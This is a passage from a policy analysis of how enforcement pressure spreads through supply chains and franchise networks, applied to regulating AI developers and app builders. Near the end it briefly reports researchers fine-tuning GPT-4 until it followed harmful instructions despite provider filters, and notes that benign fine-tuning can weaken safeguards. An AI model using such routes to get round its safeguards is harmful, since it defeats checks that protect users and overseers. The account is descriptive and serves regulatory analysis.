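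*Enforcement spillovers under different networks* (Berlinski and Gagete-Miranda, 2025) compares firms connected to an already fined company with firms connected to a company fined later. It uses employment records that every formal employer must file, inspected or not. After the fine, the number of workers with disabilities rose by 12.3% at firms in the same postcode, by 4.5% at firms with the same owner or an associate of that owner, and by 4.0% at firms whose human resources staff had previously worked at the fined company.

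Berlinski and Gagete-Miranda estimated that fines led to 3.4 times as many hires in total at neighbouring firms as at the fined firms themselves. The total was 2.4 times as large for firms linked through human resources, but only a fifth as large for firms with a common owner, mainly because those groups are small. Firms furthest from their quota reacted most, and firms that already met at least half of it did not react. Inspections did not become more frequent around fined firms, so neighbours were probably responding to news of the fines rather than to more visits.

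The human resources result is useful for AI, where neighbours matter less, because people who handle testing and compliance change jobs and take what they know about an investigation with them. But a hiring quota is easy to understand and easy for an official to check, so a firm that hears a neighbour was fined for missing one knows at once whether it is at risk. An app builder that hears about a fine for "inadequate testing" may not know, so the regulator would have to publish enough detail for others to compare their own practice.

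Two studies of American pollution rules suggest that deterrence can be local and temporary. *Joining Forces* reports that firms cut emissions at their plants after the US Environmental Protection Agency took action against competitors' plants nearby, but emissions later rose again. They did not rise again at plants close to socially responsible mutual funds that held the parent company's shares and could threaten to sell them. One case may therefore bring only a temporary improvement unless somebody keeps watching.

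In *Enforcement spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2018) studied manufacturers under the Clean Water Act. A fine reduced pollution at other plants under the same regulator, but it increased pollution at plants in the same industry under a different regulator. Increases in nearby states cancelled about half of the reduction in the state that issued the fine. The likely mechanism is that a plant that must spend more to reduce water pollution loses business to rivals across the state line. AI services cross borders more easily than most factory goods, so a national authority that acts alone could lose part of its gain in the same way. Within the European Union, authorities could reduce this loss by acting on the same kind of product at the same time.

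### Pressure from buyers on their suppliers

Clothing again provides the best evidence on what lead firms can make dependent firms do. The American retailer Gap audits its suppliers' factories about once a year for more than 700 kinds of violation, from blocked exits to unpaid overtime. A computer turns the results into a score, and factories below a fixed mark fail. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) compared factories that narrowly failed with factories that narrowly passed, using pairs of audits at 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019.

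Until 2016 a failing factory received more attention and advice from Gap's social responsibility staff but seldom lost orders. Failing had almost no effect on a factory's next score, with an estimated change of −1.2 points for 2010 to 2014 (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 1.6).

In mid-2016 Gap's purchasing managers began telling failing factories that they would lose Gap's business if they did not improve. Gap usually gave a factory a second chance, but it stopped buying from many more of those that failed twice. The factories still received advice. From then on, failing an audit raised a factory's next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass. The effect was larger among long-standing suppliers, which presumably had more to lose.

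The Gap evidence has three weaknesses. The precise estimate of zero comes from the scoring system that Gap replaced in 2015. For the short period when the new system was in use without threats, the interval runs from about −20 to 15 points, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one found after the threats began. The comparison also covers only factories near the pass mark, and a factory far below it might give up. Finally, a factory with orders at stake has a reason to hide violations as well as to correct them. Amengual and Distelhorst checked their result against audits by Better Work, an independent programme, so lenient scoring by Gap's own staff is an unlikely explanation. However, a factory that keeps a false payroll might deceive both sets of auditors.

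Even under threat, a dependent firm may not be able to comply. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports a randomised trial with 29 clothing buyers and 84 of their supplier factories in Bangladesh. Bangladesh began requiring joint safety committees of workers and managers after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. The buyers enforced that law at half of the factories first, with a little training and six months of reports, calls and visits.

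Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.16. Factory clinics that kept records saw 15–16% fewer workers. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall. At the last visit, nine or ten months after the start, the factories in the programme still complied better, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

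The factories with poor management practices did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Boudreau's explanation is that outside enforcement and a firm's own capacity complement each other, though she notes that well-managed factories differ in other ways too. A model developer that requires every app builder to test for missing allergies could expect the same pattern. A builder with a testing team would add the check, while one with three programmers might say it had done so without testing properly. Ready-made tests from the developer or the regulator would help the smaller builder, much as Gap's advice may have helped its factories once they had a reason to use it.

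*Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers industries beyond clothing, using data on 11,005 listed American companies from 2000 to 2022. Companies with at least one major corporate customer were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a recorded violation in a given year, and their penalties were 23.4% lower. Their operating performance also fell more after a serious violation, and some major customers left.

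Part of this is the sorting that complicates the garment surveys. Companies that won a major customer were already behaving better before the relationship began. Chen and colleagues interpret this as self-discipline by firms that hope to attract such customers, but large buyers may simply choose careful firms. Conduct improved further after the relationship began, which sorting alone would not explain. The data also include only the violations that authorities caught. Companies with major customers may look better behaved because they tend to be smaller, and smaller companies attract less scrutiny, although the result held when Chen and colleagues controlled for size in several ways.

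Neither Gap nor the buyers in Bangladesh were acting on a regulator's orders. Gap changed its policy because of the Rana Plaza disaster, pressure from activists and a new management team. These studies therefore show what happens once a lead firm decides to use its power, but not how a regulator gets it to decide. The American garment programme remains the closest evidence on that question.

### When the lead firm is the seller

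Unlike Gap, a model developer would have to police its own customers, and an experiment with Chilean value-added tax suggests that pressure on a company may not spread to its customers by itself.

Under a value-added tax, a firm charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. Suppose a shop buys cloth for 1,000 pesos plus 190 in tax and sells it for 1,500 plus 285 in tax. It owes the government 285 − 190 = 95 pesos. To deduct the 190, the shop needs an invoice from its supplier, and that invoice is also evidence that the supplier made a sale and owes tax on it.

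For *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) worked with the Chilean tax authority on 5,600 firms that it suspected of evasion. Half of them, chosen at random, received notice of a coming audit. According to J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*, the notice raised the share of their suppliers that declared more tax than in the previous year by 4.28 percentage points. That share was 52.07% in the comparison group. The notice had no effect on the audited firms' customers.

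The incentives explain the difference. A supplier that hides a sale saves tax, and an audit of its customer could expose the sale. A business customer wants its purchases on record because they reduce its own tax, so an audit of its supplier reveals nothing it wants to hide. In a larger experiment with over 400,000 firms, Pomeranz found that a letter threatening closer monitoring raised declared sales to final consumers, who have no use for an invoice. It did not raise declared sales between firms, where invoices had already discouraged cheating.

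The audit's effect spread to the firms whose misconduct appeared in the audited firm's own records. In AI, an audit of a hospital could work the same way. The hospital would have to explain how it knows that its AI summaries are safe, so it would ask the app builder for test results, which might lead the builder to ask the model developer for documentation. An audit of the model developer would not automatically affect app builders, because the developer doesn't need anything from them to show that its model is sound.

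A rule could change that by requiring developers to record what each large customer uses the model for and how that customer tested its product. An audit of the developer would then show officials its customers' testing too, so a customer with no tests to report would have a problem as soon as the developer received notice of an audit. The developer would also have to refuse or report customers that sent nothing, or the records would soon be empty forms. The Chilean invoices worked partly because the buyer lost money without one, so a developer would need to face a comparable loss for each missing record.

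Franchising is another reason for caution about sellers. In Weil's fast-food data, franchisee-owned outlets owed $717 more back pay per underpaid worker than company-owned outlets of the same brand, size and location. In directed investigations alone, the gap was $1,331. Franchisors had detailed standards for food and premises and could inspect the outlets, yet franchisees underpaid workers more. A franchisee has less money at stake in the brand's reputation than the company does, and it keeps what it saves on wages. Among hotels, the gap between franchised and chain-managed properties almost disappeared once Weil controlled for other differences.

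A franchisor seems to police the faults that customers notice, such as cold food, and a model developer may do the same. The developer has a strong reason to block an app that produces abuse and ends up in the newspapers. An app that silently omits an allergy from a patient's summary doesn't embarrass the developer, so a regulator would have to name that fault specifically when it presses the developer.

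### Leaks to sister firms and hidden suppliers

Pressure can also move a problem elsewhere. Between 2005 and 2017, American plants became more likely to violate the Clean Air Act after regulators penalised another plant with the same owner in the same industry and state. Changes in regulators' attention or in where firms produced did not explain this. The most likely explanation is that owners moved scarce compliance staff and money from their other plants to the penalised one. The effect appeared only at privately held firms and at plants without the resources to invest in preventing pollution. Unrelated firms did not react significantly either way, unlike the competitors in the studies of sideways effects.

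This seems to contradict the Brazilian result, where a fine improved hiring at firms with the same owner, but the two rules require different things. In Brazil, an owner who learned that inspectors were now serious could tell each of its firms to hire. Controlling a plant's emissions takes engineers, and an owner with one good engineer can't send that person to two plants at once. AI testing probably resembles pollution control more than hiring. If a small company makes a notes program and an appointment system, and a regulator investigates the notes program, the company may move its only tester to that product.

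Texas has a partial remedy for this. When inspectors there find violations at one plant, they can increase enforcement at the owner's other plants. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) evaluates this approach. This approach helps regulators find careless owners without inspecting everyone, provided that a company with high compliance costs at one plant tends to have them at the others. An AI regulator could copy the idea with little effort by asking a firm under investigation for its test records on all its products.

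Hidden subcontracting is harder to detect. A clothing factory accepts an order, passes some of the sewing to a workshop the brand has never approved, and shows the brand's auditors a compliant factory. Gap's auditors recorded unauthorised subcontracting in about 2% of audits, according to Amengual and Distelhorst. The true figure is probably higher, because an auditor spends one or two days a year at the factory and work done elsewhere leaves little trace there. Tougher audits also give a factory more reason to send work away, so its score could rise while part of Gap's clothing came from places nobody had checked.

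The AI equivalent would be an app builder that keeps an approved model for show and sends most of its customers' text to another one, perhaps an open-weight model on its own servers. The approved model's developer would see only light, ordinary use. Just as a brand can compare the size of an order with the number of sewing machines, an AI regulator could compare a builder's output with its use of the approved model. If a builder's hospitals receive 50,000 summaries a month and the approved model processes 5,000 requests, most of the work is going to another model. Neither the developer nor the hospital has both numbers, so the regulator would have to collect them.

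### Putting numbers on the spread

A regulator can combine these effects in a simple comparison before it commits staff. Let D be the number of firms that depend on a lead firm, s the pass-through, and C the cost of pressing the lead firm, measured in ordinary inspections. Let r be the number of other firms that improve for each one inspected. Pressing the lead firm changes about D × s firms. The same staff time spent on ordinary inspections changes about C × (1 + r), if every inspected firm improves. The lead firm is the better target when:

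s > C × (1 + r) / D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model developer has 500 app builders as customers and that pressing it takes as much work as 20 inspections. If the effect of inspections doesn't spread (r = 0), a pass-through of 4% is enough for pressing the developer to match them. If it spreads as the effect of fines did among Brazilian neighbours (r = 3.4), the developer must get at least 18% of its customers to change. If each published case has the effect of 21 further inspections, a tenth of Johnson's estimate, the threshold rises to 88%, and publishing 20 good cases would almost certainly be a better use of time.

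The 22-point improvement at Gap would just clear the 18% threshold. But Gap is a buyer that had already decided to act, and the improvement applies to suppliers near the pass mark. The figure is probably lower for a developer that sells to its dependent firms, and the Chilean result is consistent with zero. The calculation also overstates the effect of inspections, because 20 cases in one trade would reach many of the same firms, and Weil found that the first investigation in an area had much more effect than later ones. A regulator that doesn't know r or s should therefore start with a small number of published cases in one line of business and inspect a random sample of firms there before and after.

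### The conditions under which pressure travelled

Pressure spread in some settings and stopped in others, and the differences suggest five conditions that an AI regulator could try to create.

| Condition | Where pressure travelled | Where it stopped or reversed | What it would require in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other firms hear about the case | Directed fast-food investigations, safety press releases | Complaint investigations in fast food | Published findings, with the fault described, where app builders and their buyers will read them |
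| Firms share a market and a regulator | Independent hotels, plants in the same state | Between branded and independent hotels, plants in other states | Several cases in one trade, with other national authorities acting together |
| The lead firm puts business at risk | Gap's suppliers after mid-2016 | Gap's suppliers before then | A credible threat to suspend access to a model or to cancel a purchase |
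| The dependent firm is able to comply | Well-managed factories in Bangladesh | Badly managed factories, sister plants with few resources | Ready-made tests and advice for small app builders |
| The audited firm's records expose the other firm | Suppliers of audited firms in Chile | Customers of audited firms in Chile | Developers that must hold their customers' test records |

These studies covered restaurants, hotels, factories and taxpayers, not AI firms, so every entry in the last column is a hypothesis when applied to AI. The most doubtful is that a developer will put its own sales at risk. Large deployers are buyers, like Gap, so it would be easier to find out with them whether a threat to withdraw business changes how app builders test their products.

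## Finding legal grounds to hold a lead firm responsible

A lead firm takes a regulator's threat seriously only if a law backs it. In the garment programme that law was the hot goods provision, which let officials stop a shipment without proving that the manufacturer had underpaid anyone. Few regulators have a power like that. Others usually have to show that the lead firm itself owed a duty, and most labour law places the duty to pay legal wages on the direct employer.

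American lead firms try to arrange their business to avoid being the workers' employer, as Coburn (2024) explains in *Supply-Chain Wage Theft as Unfair Method of Competition*. Labor Department officials who blamed underpayment in sewing workshops on the prices retailers paid could do little more than urge the retailers to "come to the table".

An AI regulator would have the same difficulty under a statute that made only the seller of a medical program responsible for testing it. The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by giving model developers and deployers some duties of their own.

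### Why a lead firm may prefer not to know

Even where a lead firm can be held liable, the rules may give it a reason to ignore breaches by its dependent firms. If those firms commit b breaches a year, a court holds the lead firm liable for any one breach with probability k, and each liability costs L, the lead firm expects to lose b × k × L a year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a franchisor's outlets commit ten breaches a year and that k, the chance that the franchisor is held liable for a breach, is 10%. The franchisor expects one liability a year. It then starts auditing payrolls, which prevents half the breaches but leaves it with reports of the other half on file, so k rises to 30%. It now expects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 liabilities a year and is worse off even before it pays the auditors. Legislators can correct this by raising k for firms that don't check, lowering it for firms that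 check and act on what they find, or making it the same for all firms.

*Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?* (Ji and Weil, 2009) describes the usual franchise contract in American fast food. The franchisee pays an initial fee and then a share of its revenue, typically about 6%. The contract makes the franchisee responsible for obeying wage law, and franchisors did not explicitly monitor or punish failures to do so. Because the royalty depends on sales rather than profits, the franchisor needs to track sales but not payroll. A model developer that charges by the amount of text processed is in a similar position, since it must measure each customer's use but can bill the customer without knowing how they tested their product.

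Franchised outlets also owed more in total per investigation. Ji and Weil estimated that they owed $4,265 more than comparable company-owned outlets, about four times the average amount owed. The actual gap between the two averages can't be that large, because it would require franchisees to run no more than a quarter of the outlets, and they ran most of them. The figure is probably another raw tobit coefficient, like the deterrence estimates from the same industry, and exaggerates the difference. The evidence that franchised outlets complied less is stronger. They did worse on two other measures of compliance, and the published version, *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015), also reports far more violations there. Only the very largest franchisees did about as well as the chains themselves, perhaps because an owner with many outlets is more likely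 to get caught.

Company-owned outlets have since become rarer. In 2023 franchisees ran 86% of McDonald's restaurants and 98% of those belonging to Yum, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, according to Jacobin's *How Fast-Food Giants Hide Behind Their Franchises* (2024).

### Arguing that the worker has two employers

The doctrine of joint employment makes two companies liable for the same worker's wages. The test that the US Department of Labor proposed in April 2026 has four factors, which the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Department of Labor Proposes Rule on Joint Employer Liability* (2026) lists. They are whether the second company:

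- hires or fires the worker;
- supervises and controls the worker's schedule or conditions to a substantial degree;
- determines the rate and method of pay;
- maintains the worker's employment records.

No single factor is decisive, but the last one shows the incentive problem. A franchisor that keeps its franchisees' payroll records to check them may be supplying evidence that it is an employer.

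Courts have reached different results in different trades. Garment workers in New York's Chinatown sued a manufacturer, Liberty Apparel, in 1999, arguing that it employed them jointly with the workshops. A jury found for the workers, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010. Employees of a McDonald's franchisee in California lost in 2019, when a federal appeals court held that the company's control was directed at the quality of food and service and did not extend to wages. *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* argues that a dominant approach in such cases has essentially closed off claims against franchisors.

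The Department's own interpretation has also changed with the administration. Its 2020 rule was the first major update since 1958, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *DOL issues final rule joint employer status* (2020). *The Joint Employer Test Rewritten* (Santos, 2026) describes how a federal court struck down part of the rule in *New York v. Scalia*. The next administration rescinded the rule in 2021. The 2026 proposal largely restores the 2020 framework but omits the provisions that judges had questioned most, according to Proskauer's *There and Back Again* (2026).

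The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and bargaining, has its own test for whether a firm is a joint employer. A court threw out the Board's broader definition in 2024, and in February 2026 the Board formally reinstated one that requires "substantial direct and immediate" control over another firm's workers (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). A lead firm could therefore be an employer under one federal law but not another.

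For a small regulator, the main drawbacks are time and instability. Litigation over one manufacturer took eleven years, and 36 officials could not handle many cases that long. Lead firms also have a reason to wait if the legal ground lasts only as long as an administration. An AI regulator would do better with a duty written into the statute.

### Australia's responsible franchisors

Australia wrote such a duty in 2017. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the national labour inspectorate, had reported systematic underpayment of migrant workers by some 7-Eleven franchisees, and Parliament responded by making franchisors answerable (Parliament of Australia's *Coffee franchisor in a froth*). A franchisor is liable under section 558B of the Fair Work Act if:

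1. a franchisee, acting as a franchisee, breaks one of the listed rules on pay or records;
2. the franchisor has "a significant degree of influence or control" over the franchisee's affairs;
3. the franchisor knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this breach would occur or that a similar one was likely.

A franchisor escapes liability if it took reasonable steps to prevent its franchisees' breaches of workplace law. The provision lists what a court may consider: the size and resources of the franchise, the franchisor's ability to influence the conduct, what it did to teach franchisees the rules, how it checked compliance, how it handled complaints, and how far its contracts required franchisees to follow workplace law. In the earlier example, k is higher for franchisors that don't check, because they can be liable for breaches they could be expected to know about, and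 lower for those that check and act, because they can use the defence.

The first penalty came in June 2024, against the Australian franchisor of the 85 Degrees bakery and coffee chain. The Federal Court of Australia's *Fair Work Ombudsman v 85 Degrees Coffee Australia Pty Ltd* (2024) describes how closely the company ran its outlets. The company set their prices, supplied their products, chose their tills and security systems, and could inspect their pay records. It gave the owners no training on wages, although it knew that they spoke limited English and had little or no knowledge of Australian workplace law. Inspectors visited shops in February 2019 and sent the company their preliminary findings on 1 April. The company's lawyers did not send franchisees links to guidance until September, and they left out one franchisee that was still breaking the law.

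Eight franchisees had underpaid their staff by a total of A$32,321, and the court ordered the franchisor to pay A$1.44 million, almost 45 times as much. The same company had paid A$475,200 for underpaying its own staff by A$429,393 in 2016 and 2017. Penalties in these cases depend on the number and kind of breaches, including missing records and payslips, and the court's main purpose was to deter others. By the formula for the garment workshops, a penalty of 45 times the gain cancels the benefit of cheating even if inspectors catch only about one offender in 46. The deterrent is stronger still for a franchisor, because this one had not kept the unpaid wages itself.

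However, the penalty for the 2019 breaches came only after the chain had stopped trading in Australia.

A second case concerns how officials can prove a breach when the franchisee kept poor records. The Ombudsman alleges that Make Dough underpaid workers at three Bakers Delight shops in Tasmania, and wants the franchisor, Bakers Delight, held liable for A$642,163. Under Australian law, an employer that failed to keep the required records must disprove a claim of underpayment. In October 2025 three appeal judges decided that officials may also rely on this rule to establish the franchisee's breach in a case against the franchisor (Federal Court of Australia's *Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (2025)). Otherwise a franchisor could have benefited from its franchisee's missing payroll records. Bakers Delight denies that it is a responsible franchisor, and the court had not yet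 decided whether it was liable.

According to Sladen Legal's *Bakers Delight Case* (2025), the Ombudsman's evidence that Bakers Delight knew of the underpayments includes an audit the company itself had commissioned. Franchisors may respond by no longer commissioning audits, but that would be a mistake because, under the statute, arrangements for checking count in favour of the defence. An audit helps only if the franchisor acts on it.

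The requirement of significant influence or control would work less well for AI. The judge in the 85 Degrees case remarked that section 558B applies more easily to tightly controlled networks. A bakery chain can't loosen its control much and still keep its shops and products uniform, but a model developer can collect fees from app builders while controlling almost nothing they do. It could therefore easily avoid liability under an AI statute with the same wording.

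### Promises in place of judgments

A regulator that has a legal ground can often settle for a binding promise. The Ombudsman sued the Australian supermarket chain Coles over its contractors' underpayment of the workers who collected its trolleys, using a provision that covers anyone involved in another's breach. Coles settled the case in 2014, three years before the franchisor law, by giving the Ombudsman an enforceable undertaking.

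A promise alone may achieve little, as the case of 85 Degrees shows. The company signed an undertaking in June 2015, after an investigation into its treatment of its own workers. Outside auditors then checked its shops six times in 2016 and 2017 and found continuing breaches each time. The managing director knew of significant underpayments by October 2016, and the company went on to build its franchise network on the same practices. A court did not declare that it had broken the undertaking until December 2022. The audits still helped the Ombudsman somewhat, because they made it very hard for the company to deny later that it should have known.

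### Liability that follows the work down the chain

Some laws make the firm that commissioned the work pay the workers if their direct employer doesn't, even if that firm didn't control the work. California has required clothing manufacturers to guarantee their contractors' wages since 1999, but brands could avoid the guarantee by placing another firm between themselves and the workshop. A 2021 law closed that gap by making "brand guarantors" liable for unpaid wages however many firms stand in between. The federal survey that found violations at 80% of Southern California contractors was done in 2022, the law's first year, so it can't show whether the change worked.

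California's construction law is better designed to make lead firms check their subcontractors. Under private building contracts signed since 2018, the main contractor owes the unpaid wages of workers at any subcontractor below it. It can demand subcontractors' payroll records and withhold payment from any that don't supply them. For contracts signed since 2022, it can also owe penalties. It avoids the penalties, but not the wages, if it did not know of the underpayment, had reviewed payrolls, and acted when it learned of a problem.

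Since 1999, Germany has made main contractors in construction liable for their subcontractors' minimum wages, much as a guarantor is liable for a loan. José Pereira Félix, a Portuguese bricklayer who worked on a site in Berlin, used the rule to sue the main contractor, Wolff & Müller. In 2004 the European Court of Justice held that EU law did not in principle forbid such liability. A 2014 EU directive then required member states to let construction workers posted from abroad claim unpaid minimum wages from the contractor directly above their employer, or to adopt other suitable measures. It allows states to exempt contractors that have exercised due diligence.

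Under strict chain liability, a breach costs the lead firm the same amount, k, whether or not it checks, so it saves money by preventing breaches and gains nothing by staying ignorant of them. But wages are unusually easy to guarantee, because a payroll shows roughly what the worker is owed. When a notes program omits a patient's allergy, there is no unpaid sum for a developer or hospital group to cover. An AI statute could instead make the lead firm pay to find and correct the fault in every copy of the product, a cost that accountants can at least estimate.

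### Four lawyers and 239 chains

Washington State's campaign against "no-poach" clauses shows that a small office can have a wide effect when the legal ground fits the target. These clauses in franchise contracts barred an outlet from hiring workers from other outlets of the same chain. A worker at one Burger King could not move to another for better pay, and generally did not know why. The state's Attorney General began investigating in January 2018, after a newspaper article on the subject.

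The office treated the clauses as a breach of competition law. Each outlet is a separate employer that competes for staff, so an agreement among them not to hire one another's workers divides up the market. Rao (2020), a lawyer who worked on the campaign, explains in *When Competition Meets Labor* that the office offered each chain an "assurance of discontinuance", a written commitment filed with a state court. The chain did not have to admit wrongdoing or pay anything. If it later broke the commitment, that would be prima facie evidence of a violation, enough to prove the case unless the chain rebutted it.

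Seven fast-food chains signed agreements with Washington State within seven months. *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* (Callaci, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 239 chains by February 2020; the state's own count is 237. Each chain agreed to stop enforcing its no-poach clause nationwide, remove it from future contracts and notify its franchisees. The agreements covered nearly 200,000 locations, only about 4,700 of them in Washington, and four lawyers led the work (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *Ferguson's initiative succeeded at eliminating national no poach practices*). One chain, Jersey Mike's, refused to sign. The state sued, and the company settled before trial on the same terms plus $150,000.

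Callaci and colleagues then measured the effect on pay by comparing each chain, before and after it signed, with employers that had not signed. They used job advertisements from 2017 to 2021 and salaries that workers reported to Glassdoor from 2008 to 2021. Pay in the two groups had followed similar paths before the signings. By the end of the period, the agreements had raised advertised pay by about 6% and reported pay by about 4%. Franchise chains that had not signed may have raised pay a little too, presumably to keep their staff, so Callaci and colleagues preferred to compare the signers with employers in other industries.

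Salaried staff, who are mostly managers, gained faster than hourly workers. The agreements required chains to tell franchisees but not workers, so hourly workers probably learned of their new freedom by watching colleagues move. A regulator can avoid that delay with little effort by requiring lead firms to notify the people a change is meant to help. Another study, by Lafontaine, Saattvic and Slade, found sizeable gains in fast food but attributed them to antitrust enforcement more broadly, of which Washington's campaign was one part.

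The campaign was easier than most enforcement. The franchisor had written the clause into its own standard contract, so one signature at headquarters removed it from every outlet without any action by franchisees. Officials could find the clause in the disclosure documents that franchisors must give to prospective franchisees. The chains also gave up little by signing, which mattered because the legal theory was contested. The US Department of Justice argued that most such clauses needed a fuller analysis, in which the state would have to prove market power. No American court had ruled the clauses illegal when the research institute IZA summarised an early version of the pay study. A chain told to police wages at all its outlets would have had far more reason to fight.

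Model developers also use standard contracts, and a regulator could probably get a harmful term removed from them just as easily. A clause that forbids customers from publishing their test results would be a natural target. Requiring every app builder to run tests is different, because each builder has to act, and pass-through could be anywhere between zero and one.

### What the statute needs

The cases suggest six provisions that would let a small regulator reach past the direct offender:

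1. A duty on the lead firm itself that depends on what it *could* control, such as access to its model or its choice of supplier. If the duty depends on the control it actually exercises, the firm can escape by exercising less.
2. A way to prove the dependent firm's breach without a separate case against it. Section 558B allows this even where nobody has sued the franchisee. Missing test records should count against the firms involved, as missing payrolls do in Australia.
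3. Liability for what the lead firm should have known. A letter from the regulator should settle the question from the day it arrives, as the letter of 1 April 2019 did for 85 Degrees. Two officials can send a great many letters.
4. A defence for firms that took reasonable steps, with a list of what counts. It should cover penalties but not the cost of correcting the fault.
5. Penalties based on the chance of detection and not on the harm in the individual case.
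6. A power to accept binding commitments, with a rule like Washington's that breaking one is evidence of a violation. Without it, the regulator has to prove the original case from the beginning.

A regulator that lacks some of these may find a substitute in another field of law, as Washington did when it used competition law to address what was largely a problem of low pay. Coburn similarly argues that the Federal Trade Commission could treat underpayment in supply chains as an unfair method of competition. Such a theory will probably face a challenge in court, so it suits demands that lead firms can meet cheaply.

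### Will lead firms drop their small partners?

Businesses object that liability for others makes partnerships too risky. The US Department of Labor makes this argument for its 2026 proposal, saying it would give businesses "more confidence to invest in partnerships" (Schwabe's *Joint Employer Status Under the FLSA, FMLA, and MSPA* (2026)). The effects could be large, since franchising covers about 730,000 establishments and 8.4 million workers in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Myth vs Reality Franchising*, which disputes Weil's view of the industry.

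The departure of 85 Degrees from Australia is weak evidence for the objection, because the parent company decided to close the business in July 2022, seven months before the Ombudsman brought the franchisor case. By then it was already facing a case over its own employees, and it may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to leave.

A lead firm that wants to reduce its risk could take the work in-house, drop its smaller partners or give up control over them. Taking work in-house might well help fast-food workers, given how much better company-owned outlets complied. In AI, a developer that built its own notes program would be responsible for the whole product, which would make the regulator's job easier, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Dropping small partners would be worse, because they could turn to open-weight models, where no developer could control what they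 did.

Giving up control would defeat the purpose of the law, and the first provision in the list is meant to prevent it. The reasonable-steps defence can give developers less reason to drop small builders if it takes account of size, as the Australian one does, and if a developer can satisfy it by giving those builders ready-made tests and checking the results. The statute could also require a developer to give a builder time to correct a fault before cutting it off, much as Gap usually gave a failing factory a second chance. Some builders would still lose access, which would be a harm if they could have tested their products but were too small for anyone to have asked them to, though not if they were unable to test them.

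## Testing model developers as the chokepoint

Only the model developer can change the model that hospitals' and employers' software depends on. Regulators have also started with developers, so there is already some evidence of what pressure on them can do. In June 2026 the US government forced one developer to withdraw two models, and in August the AI Office sent developers its first formal demands.

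### A layer of about thirty firms

Developers do best on coverage because there are few of them. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. That is roughly one company for each official in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Even fewer companies build the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies the unit has to hold to account. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

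It is harder to say how much downstream use depends on these firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. That figure is three years old and covers only one route to one developer's models. The map by Cen and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because it counts announced relationships, not use. The AI Office could ask each developer how many business customers it has in each sector, provided the Office can connect the question to one of the developer's duties under the AI Act.

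### How developers police their customers

A developer can write a usage policy, ban accounts, check who its customers are and build limits into the model.

A usage policy is a contract term in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. It costs the developer almost nothing and probably achieves little by itself. It is even weaker when the customer's contract is with another company. For example, ByteDance accessed OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, so OpenAI would have had to rely partly on Microsoft to enforce its terms.

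Account bans help enforce the policy, but they often come late. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators had already used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims had spread far enough to draw official denials.

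Identity checks can be strict. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Next Web. But checking the person who opens an account doesn't cover whoever uses it later. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

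Technical limits include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further on their own data) through OpenAI's interface until it acted on harmful instructions. Neither OpenAI's inspection of the training data nor its filters stopped them. Another experiment showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so an app builder that trains a model on clinic letters might do this without noticing.

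Limits can also block legitimate work. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes that model as lacking the guardrails that block this kind of work.

These examples involve propaganda and hacking, which embarrass a developer when newspapers report them. None involves a developer cutting off a paying customer because the customer had not tested its medical software. A regulator that wants developers to do this would have to ask explicitly, much as Gap's purchasing managers had to tell factories that they would lose orders if they failed an audit.

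### What the paid interface shows

The developer sees only the text that passes through its service, so it can't tell whether a doctor corrected a summary or whether the patient had a reaction. With hiring software, the developer might see a request to rank forty applications, but it would not know whether a manager read the bottom thirty or whether anyone told the applicants about the AI.

Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the deployer decides who uses the system, for which tasks and with what human checks. The Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so a clinic that uses such a system will hold the best record of what happened there. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to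 高.

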